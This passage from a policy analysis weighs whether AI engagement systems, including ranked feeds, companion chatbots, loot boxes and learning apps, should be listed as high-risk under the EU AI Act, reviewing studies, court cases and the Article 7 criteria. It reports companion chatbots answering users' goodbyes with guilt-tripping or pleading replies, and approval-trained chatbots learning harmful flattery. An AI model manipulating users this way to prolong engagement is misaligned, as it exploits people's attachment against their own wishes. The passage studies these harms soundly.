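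The report does not assess addictive design against the criteria for Annex III. It therefore does not show that engagement systems are less dangerous than the listed uses, or that the Commission found them equally dangerous but refused to act.

**AI companions** came up under both the bans and Annex III. The Commission listed protections that might already apply, including the bans, the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI, and data protection law. Because these products are spreading, it plans to monitor them closely over the coming years and check whether those protections are enough.

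The Commission did assess some related uses. It found that AI for self-taught learning does not "in most cases" pose risks equivalent to those already listed, citing limited evidence of serious harm and no known incidents. This seems to support keeping the language app off the high-risk list, but the Commission was asked about personalised learning, not reminders or streaks. The Commission also rejected listing systems that help online services give suitable visibility to public-interest media. Such a system may influence what people see, as a recommender does, but its aim is not to keep them watching.

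The next assessment is due in 2026, and none was known to have been published by early December. The Commission has said it will pay particular attention to the subjects it marked for monitoring, and it has asked national authorities to look out for risky systems that fall within an Annex III area but not under a listed use. Those authorities will have little information about engagement systems, because the Act's duties to report serious incidents apply to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to a feed or a game as such. Most of the evidence that could justify a listing will therefore have to come from researchers, complaints and investigations under other laws.

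## What the evidence shows about harm and benefit

Most studies of engagement test whole products. Someone who gives up a video app for a month loses the AI that ranks the videos, but also the videos themselves, the comments, messages from friends and a reason to take the phone to bed. If that person then sleeps better, researchers cannot tell which of these changes was responsible. The AI Act regulates AI systems, so the most useful studies for classification change only what the AI does. Few studies do this, and most of those measure something other than health.

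### Ranked feeds

The clearest test of ranking was done on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The study compared these with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

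The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| What participants rated | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
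| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random ranked tweet was angrier than a random new one about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.06 would mean that readers preferred the ranked tweet only about 52% of the time.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend longer on the platform. The audit suggests that users' stated preference for the ranked feed explains little of this extra time, and that they like its selection of political tweets less. This supports the complaint that engagement is a poor measure of what users want. It is weaker evidence that ranking harms them, because they still slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

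The audit isolates the effect of the ranking well, but it covers only one point in time, and the platform has since changed its formula several times. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It did not measure sleep, compulsive use or mood over time.

In an older and longer experiment around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from a ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Milli and colleagues note that the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other political side.

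They also note that the experiment could not detect how ranking changes what people post as they learn what gets attention. A person whose own feed switches to date order still reads posts written for the ranked one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one user leaves the ranked feed, and removing ranking for everyone could have a larger or smaller effect. It was also about politics, so the lack of change in attitudes does not show that the extra time was harmless to health.

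The best evidence on self-control is also a few years old. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They paid some participants to cut their use of social media and similar apps for three weeks. This group kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Other participants received an optional tool for setting their own daily limits, which reduced their use by about 16%.

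People who were happy with how much they used their phones would have little reason to restrict themselves. The economists' model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it measures use people would rather avoid, not illness. Because the experiment covered whole apps, it cannot show how much of the problem would remain if the same apps ranked everything by date.

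### Goodbyes to AI companions

Companion chatbots are easier to test because researchers can change a single message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) began with an audit of six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

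Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

These shares apply only to conversations in which the user says goodbye. In two sets of real chats with modern AI companions, users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations. If 37% of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, such replies would appear in about 4% of all conversations. The figure would be higher for the most engaged users, who say goodbye more often.

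To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and send a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. People who got the neutral goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more. Those who got a plea that the chatbot existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.

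Some people stayed out of curiosity, others out of anger, and many out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Of the participants whose further messages the researchers examined, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

This is good evidence that a line of text can keep people engaged after they meant to stop. But the delay was about a minute and a half at most, in a single paid session, and the researchers measured engagement, not health. The audit also cannot show why commercial apps produce these replies. Training for engagement is one explanation, but the same line might come from a character that a user wrote to be clingy, or from a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction.

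Companies may also face some commercial pressure against the practice. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the worst effects. The curiosity message kept people longest and drew few negative reactions, so a company that tested for both engagement and complaints might keep that one.

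### Month-long trials of chatbots

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI published the first large trial of how chatbots affect people over several weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants received $100 for finishing, according to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

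Participants felt slightly less lonely by the end of the month, but they also spent less time socialising with other people. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could have had the same effect.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they had started. The associations were small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for dependence. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so this result, which headlines about harmful chatbots often rely on, does not show that heavy use caused the changes. A bad month, for example, could lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to feel lonelier.

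In the comparison that isolates the AI's behaviour, people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those with text. Yet after allowing for time spent, they were less dependent on the chatbot and slightly less lonely, though these advantages shrank with longer daily use. So the design that made people talk longer did not make them worse off at these low levels of use. The average participant spent only about five minutes a day, far less than a devoted user of a companion app.

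Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing the feature that worries critics. They adjusted the internal activity of one open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because the versions differed only in this respect, the trial isolates the effect of the AI's behaviour better than any other study here.

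The warmer versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. But they felt less and less understood. The researchers describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also study in addiction.

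After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05. The warmer versions lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect faded. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, whichever version they used.

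The warm versions had their biggest advantage after short conversations, which is when developers usually collect ratings for training. Engagement and attachment also both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a company that searched only for the most engaging setting would have chosen the one that produced the most attachment, without intending to. The experiments with simulated users described earlier showed that training for approval can teach a chatbot harmful behaviour, and this trial adds evidence from real people about a milder kind. No model in the trial was trained on engagement, so the link between such training and attachment is an inference.

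### Companions over a year

Four weeks may be too short for serious effects to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower well-being. Time spent with others in person accounted for most of this link: heavier users spent less time this way, and people who did so had lower well-being.

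The link is real but tiny. A person whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through this indirect route. Initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being. Later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being were also all measured in the same follow-up survey, so the data cannot show which changed first. For example, users may turn to Character.AI after losing touch with friends.

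Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, and those doing very badly or very well may have been the most likely to drop out. Like most long studies, this one examined the product as a whole, so it provides no evidence on whether a version of Character.AI trained without engagement targets would have had a different effect.

AI companions also help some people, at least briefly. An older study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people who talked to a chatbot daily for a week were significantly less lonely after the session than a control group on four of the seven days. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes another experiment in which daily texting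 with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

How beneficial an AI companion appears therefore depends largely on what it is compared with. It compares well with an evening of watching videos and less well with a new friend, and the studies do not show which of the two it usually replaces.

Trials also assign chatbots to people who may not want them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared conversations with an AI and with a human partner, and found the AI's support better only when people had chosen it. If this holds more widely, trials that assign chatbots at random will understate the benefit to willing users. The study also found that the conversations shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen the AI, so people may choose a companion partly because they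 have already used one.

### Variable rewards and loot boxes

Loot boxes are video game items with random contents, often sold for money. In 2018, David Zendle and Paul Cairns published a survey of 7,422 gamers in which people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Later surveys have repeatedly found the same pattern.

A survey cannot show that loot boxes cause gambling problems, because people who already gamble too much may be drawn to them. That would still matter, since the games would then be earning a large share of their money from people with a disorder. Regulators might keep all children away from loot boxes if the boxes create new problem gamblers, but spending limits might do more good if they mainly attract existing ones.

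The European Parliament's resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025), which calls for rules on loot boxes, reports that 64% of minors who play video games spend between €1 and €20 a month. Those sums would trouble few families. If there is harm, it falls on the small number of players who spend far more, so average spending is a poor measure of it.

Hardly any of this research concerns AI, because the odds in a typical loot box are fixed. A model that adjusts rewards to each player could plausibly make the problem worse by learning which players respond most to a near miss. Game companies can easily test this and have strong reasons to, but their tests measure retention and spending. Independent researchers would need access to the same systems and would also have to measure debts and lost sleep.

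### Learning and exercise

Engagement techniques can benefit people. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner pooled earlier experiments on points, badges and similar features in education and found that these features improved learning by about 0.49 standard deviations. That effect is much larger than nearly all the harms described above. The gains in motivation and behaviour were smaller and held up less well when they looked only at the most rigorous studies.

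One of the best trials on exercise is BE ACTIVE, published in 2024. It followed 1,062 American adults at raised risk of heart disease, who all had a step tracker and a daily goal. Those who also played a simple game with points and levels walked about 540 more steps a day over a year than those who did not. Players began each week with a stock of points and lost some every day they missed their goal. The game used the same fear of loss that keeps people attached to a streak, but to encourage exercise that the players and their doctors wanted.

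These results are evidence against treating streaks and rewards as harmful in themselves. They do not show that AI makes such features more beneficial, because most of the games followed fixed rules. The studies also measured outcomes that users wanted, which can differ from engagement. For example, a language app that trains its reminders to increase daily opens could do so without its users learning any more Spanish, and a meta-analysis of classroom badges would not detect this.

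There is a little evidence about AI designed for well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the companion that let every user leave in the farewell audit. People who used it reported greater resilience, but it had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The participants were not clinical patients, so many had little depression to reduce. The researchers also accept that some of the benefit may have come from general attention, or from participants giving the answers they thought were wanted. Together with the audit, the trial suggests that an AI companion can help people modestly without trying to stop them leaving, though one app is too few to show how common this is.

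### The special panel and the small average effects

In March 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appointed the child psychiatrist Jörg Fegert and the researcher Maria Melchior to lead a panel on child safety online. Their report, *Child safety online*, was published in July. It says that much of the research on social media and minors' health is correlational and allows no causal conclusions. The co-chairs nonetheless find "sufficient indications to warrant actions to protect minors online".

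Researchers report that heavy social media use is associated with poor sleep, anxiety and depression, and that variable rewards and endless scrolling contribute to compulsive use. They describe the effects on adolescents' sleep and well-being as "generally small" and dependent on context, and say the link with depression runs both ways.

Some of the better causal evidence concerns sleep. Programmes that cut teenagers' screen use late in the evening have lengthened their sleep and improved their alertness the next day. But these programmes restricted screen use in general, and reading a novel on a tablet might also have kept the teenagers awake, so the results don't show whether engagement-maximising ranking itself harms sleep.

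The report makes more cautious claims than some politicians who cite such research. The European Parliament stated in November 2025 that studies had shown excessive social media use can affect minors' brain development. Fegert and Melchior write that research on screens and the developing brain is largely correlational, and they reject talk of "brain rot" as lacking medical support. In its resolution, Parliament says that one in four young people shows problematic smartphone use, while the co-chairs cite World Health Organization data in which one in ten adolescents shows signs of problematic social media use. The two figures cover different behaviour, and neither measures how many of these young people would be well if they used a different app.

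On AI companions, the co-chairs rely mostly on early signals. They cite a survey of Irish, French, German and Swedish teenagers in which more than 86% used AI tools, and over half of those users discussed intimate or personal matters with them. Users were more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. But anxious teenagers have an obvious reason to seek advice from AI, so this association is little evidence that using AI causes anxiety.

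Sceptics argue from the same kind of data that there is little to regulate. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Effects were also small in experiments with adults. In 2025, Allcott and colleagues reported that people who gave up Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who gave it up for only one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

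So the two sides largely agree about the size of the average effect, but disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is uncertain. Fegert and Melchior want companies to have to show that their services are safe before offering them to minors, and propose an EU-wide restriction for children under 13 that would also cover AI companions. A sceptic would object that requiring proof of safety first reverses the normal burden of proof, that nobody can prove a product harms no one, and that services isolated teenagers value might disappear in the meantime.

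The co-chairs' strongest argument is that companies hold the logs and run the experiments that could settle many of these questions, and researchers usually see neither. If regulators wait for proof from outside researchers, companies benefit from withholding their data. But this is a better argument for making companies investigate and share what they find than for any particular restriction.

### How an average can hide harm

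Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion chatbot, and researchers measure their well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot raises the score of 950 people by 1 point and lowers the score of the other 50 by 15 points. The average change is:

(950 × 1 − 50 × 15) ÷ 1,000 = +0.2

A trial that reported only averages would show a negligible benefit, even though one user in twenty was much worse off. If scores had a standard deviation of 20, the average benefit would be 0.01 standard deviations, too small for any of the trials above to detect.

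Researchers can detect harm by counting the people who got worse in each group. Suppose 3% of a control group also lost 15 points over the same period, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The share in the chatbot group would then be about 8%. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, 80 cases against 30 would be hard to dismiss as chance. With only 100 in each group, 8 against 3 could easily be chance. A control group is essential because some people get worse in any month, and without one they would all appear to have been harmed by the product.

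The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best real example. Its warm chatbots had no average effect on health, but over the month 23% of participants reported increasing sadness at the end of conversations and decreasing liking for the chatbot. There was one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. When people also discussed personal matters, as users of companions generally do, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

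This shows that a change in a minority may not appear in an average, but it doesn't show that the minority came to harm. The pattern is a warning sign based on people's ratings, not a diagnosis. The participants were also ordinary adults who talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, so the trial could not show how it would affect a lonely 15-year-old who used it for hours.

The argument about averages also has a weakness, because it can be made about any null result. A harmless product would show an average effect of zero too, and a critic can always suggest that some unmeasured group is suffering. Researchers who test enough subgroups will eventually find one that looks worse by chance. Averages can also hide benefits. A chatbot might do little for most users but a great deal for fifty people who have nobody else to talk to.

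A small average effect does not settle whether an engagement system seriously harms some users. Such harm is most plausible when there is independent reason to think a particular group is vulnerable, such as children or people with gambling problems. Researchers can name those groups in advance and recruit enough people from them to get a clear answer. Few trials of engagement systems have done so, partly because it is hard to justify deliberately exposing vulnerable people to a product that may harm them.

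### The US trials

US courts have examined the kind of individual case that averages leave out. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) says the companies were held liable for deciding to design their services to be addictive. They appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), so a higher court could still reverse the verdict.

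A much larger case against Meta went to trial in August in Oakland, California. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that four states were the first of 29 to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws, and that the trial also covered claims by all 29 that it had illegally collected children's data. The jury was only advisory and the final decision was left to the judge, but the case ended in a settlement. The judge approved a payment of $17.1 billion (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

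In the Los Angeles case, a jury heard both sides and held the companies' designs responsible for harm to one person. The plaintiff in a civil case of this kind generally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. The verdict is a finding about what caused her harm, which surveys cannot provide. It is also consistent with the small average effects. If a design seriously harms one user in a thousand, a jury can be right that it harmed her even though a survey of the other 999 correctly finds little harm.

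An individual case does not show how many other users have suffered in the same way, which a regulator would need to know before placing duties on a whole category of products. Nor does it isolate the AI's role, because a claim that a service is addictive by design can rest on autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications as much as on a ranking model.

The settlement establishes less, despite being almost 3,000 times as large. It left the states' claims undecided, and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a long trial and the risk of a worse result. The claims were mainly about what Meta told the public and how it handled children's data, so even a ruling for the states would not have measured how a feed affects health.

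Documents disclosed in such cases may be more useful for classification than the verdicts. One allegation Bansal reports is that Meta designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what its own researchers had told it. In internal experiments, companies can compare two versions of a ranking model on millions of people while keeping everything else the same, which outside researchers have rarely been able to do.

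## Which engagement systems would meet the test for high-risk

An argument for adding engagement systems to Annex III needs four premises:

1. The systems pose a risk to people's health or fundamental rights.
2. The risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed.
3. Existing law does not remove the risk.
4. Legislators can define which systems they mean.

The third premise depends on how well consumer, platform and data protection law work in practice. The other three may be true of some products but not others. Proof that companion chatbots endanger lonely teenagers would not justify regulating apps that teach Spanish, so supporters of listing have to make their case separately for each type of system.

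### The risk to health and rights

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, rejects the first premise. ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category" and points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It also says that the European Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television.

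ITIF is right about the diagnosis, since the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder but not addiction to social media. However, Article 7 refers to harm to health, and people can damage their health without having an addiction. A 14-year-old who sleeps five hours a night because of a video app has a health problem, whether or not doctors call the habit an addiction. The comparison with books is a better objection to the fourth premise, because it suggests that the definition is too broad without implying that nobody is harmed.

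The uses already in Annex III did not have to pass a clinical test either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's risk levels to an abstract assessment by legislators and the European Commission. New entries face a stricter standard because the Commission looks for a "demonstrable and comparable risk". Campaigners may therefore need better evidence for a new use than legislators had for some of the existing ones.

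The reports of harm are most serious for AI companions. Figueroa (2026) describes a group of women distressed when a popular "boyfriend app" suddenly closed, and a husband who had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend. In a third case, a teenager in Florida took his own life after exchanges with a chatbot that, his mother alleges, encouraged self-harm. None of these reports proves that the product caused the harm, and the distress over the closure also shows how much users valued the app. A commentary from Cambridge University's Bennett School (2025) suggests that the features that make companions comforting, such as constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall, also make dependence more likely.

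In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted sessions with five widely used companion apps and counted 276 dark patterns. All five apps had an in-app currency, which can obscure how much real money people are spending. Three gave users a daily reward for opening the app. Three had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character, and reaching a new level could unlock more intimacy. One app included slot-machine games. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, a character on Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" The audit shows what new users encounter, but the researchers did not measure how this affects them.

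Showing a risk to fundamental rights does not require medical evidence. Rauh and colleagues report that the companies behind two of the apps, Linky and Nomi, claimed the right to use people's data for "any purpose", even though users may tell a companion things they tell nobody else. But data protection law already covers this problem, and a companion with no engagement target could have the same terms.

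### The Article 7 criteria

The second premise requires a comparison with the uses already listed. *Article 7* gives the Commission eleven criteria for making it:

- (a) the system's intended purpose
- (b) how widely people use it or are likely to use it
- (c) the type and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive data such as details of health or sex life
- (d) how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
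- (e) the harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about harm, which documented allegations can demonstrate
- (f) how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on one group
- (g) how far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out
- (h) any imbalance of power, or vulnerability due to factors such as age, knowledge or circumstances
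- (i) how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- (j) the size and likelihood of the benefits
- (k) how far existing EU law provides redress, apart from claims for damages, and prevents or substantially reduces the risk

The criteria have no weights and no pass mark, and the European Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them.

The Act also does not specify which listed use is the benchmark. In its 2026 review, the Commission compared some proposed uses with listed uses in the same area. It concluded that AI cameras that detect traffic offences or monitor crowds pose less risk than the listed police uses. Its main reasons were that the consequences of traffic offences are less intrusive than those of crimes, and that crowd monitoring has no direct effect on fundamental rights. Such cameras can film very large numbers of people, so the decision suggests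 the Commission gives more weight to severity than to scale.

Emotion recognition is the listed use closest to an AI companion. That entry can cover a voice companion but not a text-only one, although both could make users equally dependent. This only partly supports the second premise, because legislators were largely concerned that emotion recognition is unreliable and may discriminate.

How large a system's harm appears depends on how the Commission counts it. In an invented example, a credit-scoring system assesses a million people and wrongly refuses 1% of them, while a video feed with 100 million users makes one in 10,000 of them seriously ill. Each system harms 10,000 people, but the risk to any one person is a hundred times lower with the feed. If everyone who becomes ill is among the feed's five million teenage users, however, the risk to a teenager is one in 500. Criterion (f) covers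 severity, the number of people affected and effects on particular groups, so the Commission could reasonably consider any of these figures.

The table applies eight of the criteria to the four example systems. The ratings are the author's own judgements, not the Commission's.

| Criterion | Short-video feed | Language app | Mobile game | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of use (b) | Very high | High | High | Moderate, growing fast |
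| Harm already caused (e) | One jury finding, many allegations, small average effects | Little known | A link with gambling problems, cause unclear | Serious allegations, little proof of cause |
| Severity and number affected (f) | Severe for a few, slight for very many | Slight | Severe for a few heavy spenders | Very severe for a few |
| Dependence on the outcome (g) | Low for most adults, higher for teenagers whose friends all use it | Low | Low for most, high for compulsive players | High for attached users |
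| Imbalance of power (h) | High for minors | Low | High for children and people with gambling problems | High |
| Reversibility (i) | Poor if health suffers | Good | Refunds are possible, but debts may last | Poor if health suffers |
| Benefits (j) | Moderate | High | Modest | Moderate, perhaps high for some isolated people |
| Existing remedies (k) | Strongest on very large platforms | Enough for a small risk | Partial | Weakest of the four |

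On these ratings, the AI companion probably meets the test and the language app clearly does not. The feed and the game are borderline, and the case for classing them as high-risk is much stronger for minors than for adults.

Whether the companion meets the test depends heavily on criterion (e), which covers significant concerns and documented allegations as well as proven harm. If the Commission required proof of causation, the companion might not meet it, because the best month-long trial found no average effect on health.

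The extent of use is easier to establish. Rauh and colleagues cite counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. They also cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. *AI chatbots want you hooked* (The Star, 2025) reports that most of the teenage Character.AI users its columnist interviewed spent several hours a day on the service, though they were not a representative sample.

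The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* argues that marketing a chatbot as a companion gives it more influence, especially over minors and emotionally vulnerable people. That supports a high rating for imbalance of power. Criterion (c) strengthens the case, because a companion's logs may include details of users' health and sex lives.

The reversibility rating mostly follows from the ratings for harm. Under the Act, harm to health never counts as easily reversible, so a company could not argue that users would recover if they deleted the app.

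### Deciding about people and influencing them

Most of the uses in Annex III involve a judgement about someone, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or grant them asylum. The person usually has little control over the result. A job applicant cannot opt out of a rejection, whereas someone who dislikes a feed can close it. An opponent of listing engagement systems could therefore argue that they do not belong in the annex, and that criterion (g) should count against nearly all of them.

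The distinction is real, but Annex III does not follow it consistently. One of its 25 entries covers AI intended to influence how people vote, even though voters can ignore the message. Another includes AI that places targeted job advertisements, which affects who hears about a vacancy but does not decide who gets the job. The entry for emotion recognition can apply even if the only person who sees the result is the user.

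There is good reason to be stricter about elections than about games. A voter who resists manipulation still has to live under a government elected by people who were manipulated, while a player who resists a game's offers loses nothing. But this difference does not show that harm to people who fail to resist is too minor to regulate.

The argument that users can leave is weakest for minors, who tend to have less self-control than adults and may lose touch with friends if they leave an app their whole class uses. Adults can face a similar problem. In a 2023 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American university students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram if other students stayed, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included.

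People who depend on a product may be unable to leave it. Someone attached to an AI companion cannot easily take the relationship to a competitor, and the company can change the companion at any time. Rauh and colleagues note that users were distressed when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. But attachment alone proves little, since people also find it hard to give up a football club or a long-running television series. Attachment matters more when a company exploits it, for example by having the companion plead with a user who is trying to cancel.

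Another reason not to leave the problem to individual users is that the losses are large in total but small for each person. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the EU's proposals still make users do too much of the work. It cites the Commission's estimate that the proposed Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, which may be too little to make someone spend an evening changing settings.

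But losing €30 a year is far less serious than wrongly losing a job, and the estimate also covers other problems, such as those with subscriptions and influencer marketing. Scale alone therefore does not make the average adult's loss equivalent to the harm from listed uses. The replies about minors and dependence are stronger, and they support listing only some engagement systems.

### Four ways to draw the line

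ITIF's point about books and television is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because almost everyone who makes media wants to hold an audience. A workable entry would need to refer to something an inspector can check.

The next table shows how four possible entries would apply to the example systems and to a fitness app that trains its reminders to help people complete a running plan. The feed is on a very large platform, and the companion has two million users. These judgements are also the author's own.

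| The entry covers AI that... | Feed | Language app | Game | Companion | Fitness app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aims to increase time, visits or spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ranks content on a very large platform | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| personalises a service that minors use | Yes | Yes | Yes | If minors use it | If minors use it |
| personalises streaks, unpredictable rewards or pleas to stay | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it personalises streaks |

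Three of these entries cover the language app, which fails the Article 7 test. The entry based on platform size excludes the app, but it also excludes the companion, which probably passes.

An inspector can check a system's objective if the company keeps records of how it trained the model. But many consumer apps try to bring people back, so a high-risk entry based on objectives could cover a recipe app that learns which dishes users return for. It could also miss a chatbot trained on users' approval, like the withdrawn version of GPT-4o.

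Companies could also rename their objectives. The Star reports that Artem Rodichev, founder of the chatbot company Ex-Human, said conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement". If saying so made a product high-risk, few founders would repeat it, and a company might instead say that it optimises for "meaningful sessions". At Pinterest, saving images helps to predict whether people will return, so a company can pursue engagement by giving its model a target that sounds quite different.

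User numbers are harder to disguise, and the European Parliament used them in its 2023 amendment on recommender systems. But they measure how many people a system reaches, not how badly it might harm any one of them or whether it is designed to increase engagement. A company close to the threshold might also try to split its service in two to stay below it.

Several recent laws and proposals depend on the user's age. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms accessible to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security, unless the provider is a micro or small enterprise (Galissaire, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, 2026). The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would add protection for children. California lawmakers passed a bill that would stop social media platforms from algorithmically recommending content to users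 under 16, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026).

An entry based on age would focus on an especially vulnerable group. But a recommender can help a 15-year-old find chemistry videos as well as keep them up at night, and the entry would not protect adults with gambling problems. An exemption for small enterprises could also leave out companion apps run by small teams. Providers might write "18+" in their terms while knowing that teenagers use the service, so the entry would have to depend on who actually uses it, which would require estimating or checking ages.

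A list of techniques would be clearer for product teams, but it could easily include harmless features. A US bill, the Addictive Design Act, would stop companies from offering minors chatbots with features classed as addictive. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), these include typing bubbles, avatars, the use of personal information from earlier conversations, and conversations that can last more than two hours. An AI maths tutor that remembers a pupil's trouble with fractions could fall under the bill. Companies could also replace a listed technique with a new one that has the same effect.

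The audit by Rauh and colleagues suggests that people can recognise manipulative techniques fairly consistently. After discussing their findings for each app, two researchers disagreed about only 23 of the 276 dark patterns, or 8%. Many of the disputes were about degree, such as whether a reward for inviting friends was manipulative or ordinary marketing. A regulator and a company's lawyers would probably disagree more often, because they have more at stake.

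### Learning and fitness apps

People who warn about over-reach usually point to apps that help people learn or exercise. Yves Benchimol, chief executive of the walking app WeWard, argued in a public letter that the planned Digital Fairness Act would treat all gamified services as inherently bad. He says streaks and badges help people form good habits, and that nobody would stop a gym from rewarding members who come regularly. He cites research in which similar apps led people to walk over 20% more, and says WeWard's users spend a few minutes a day in the app but hours walking outdoors.

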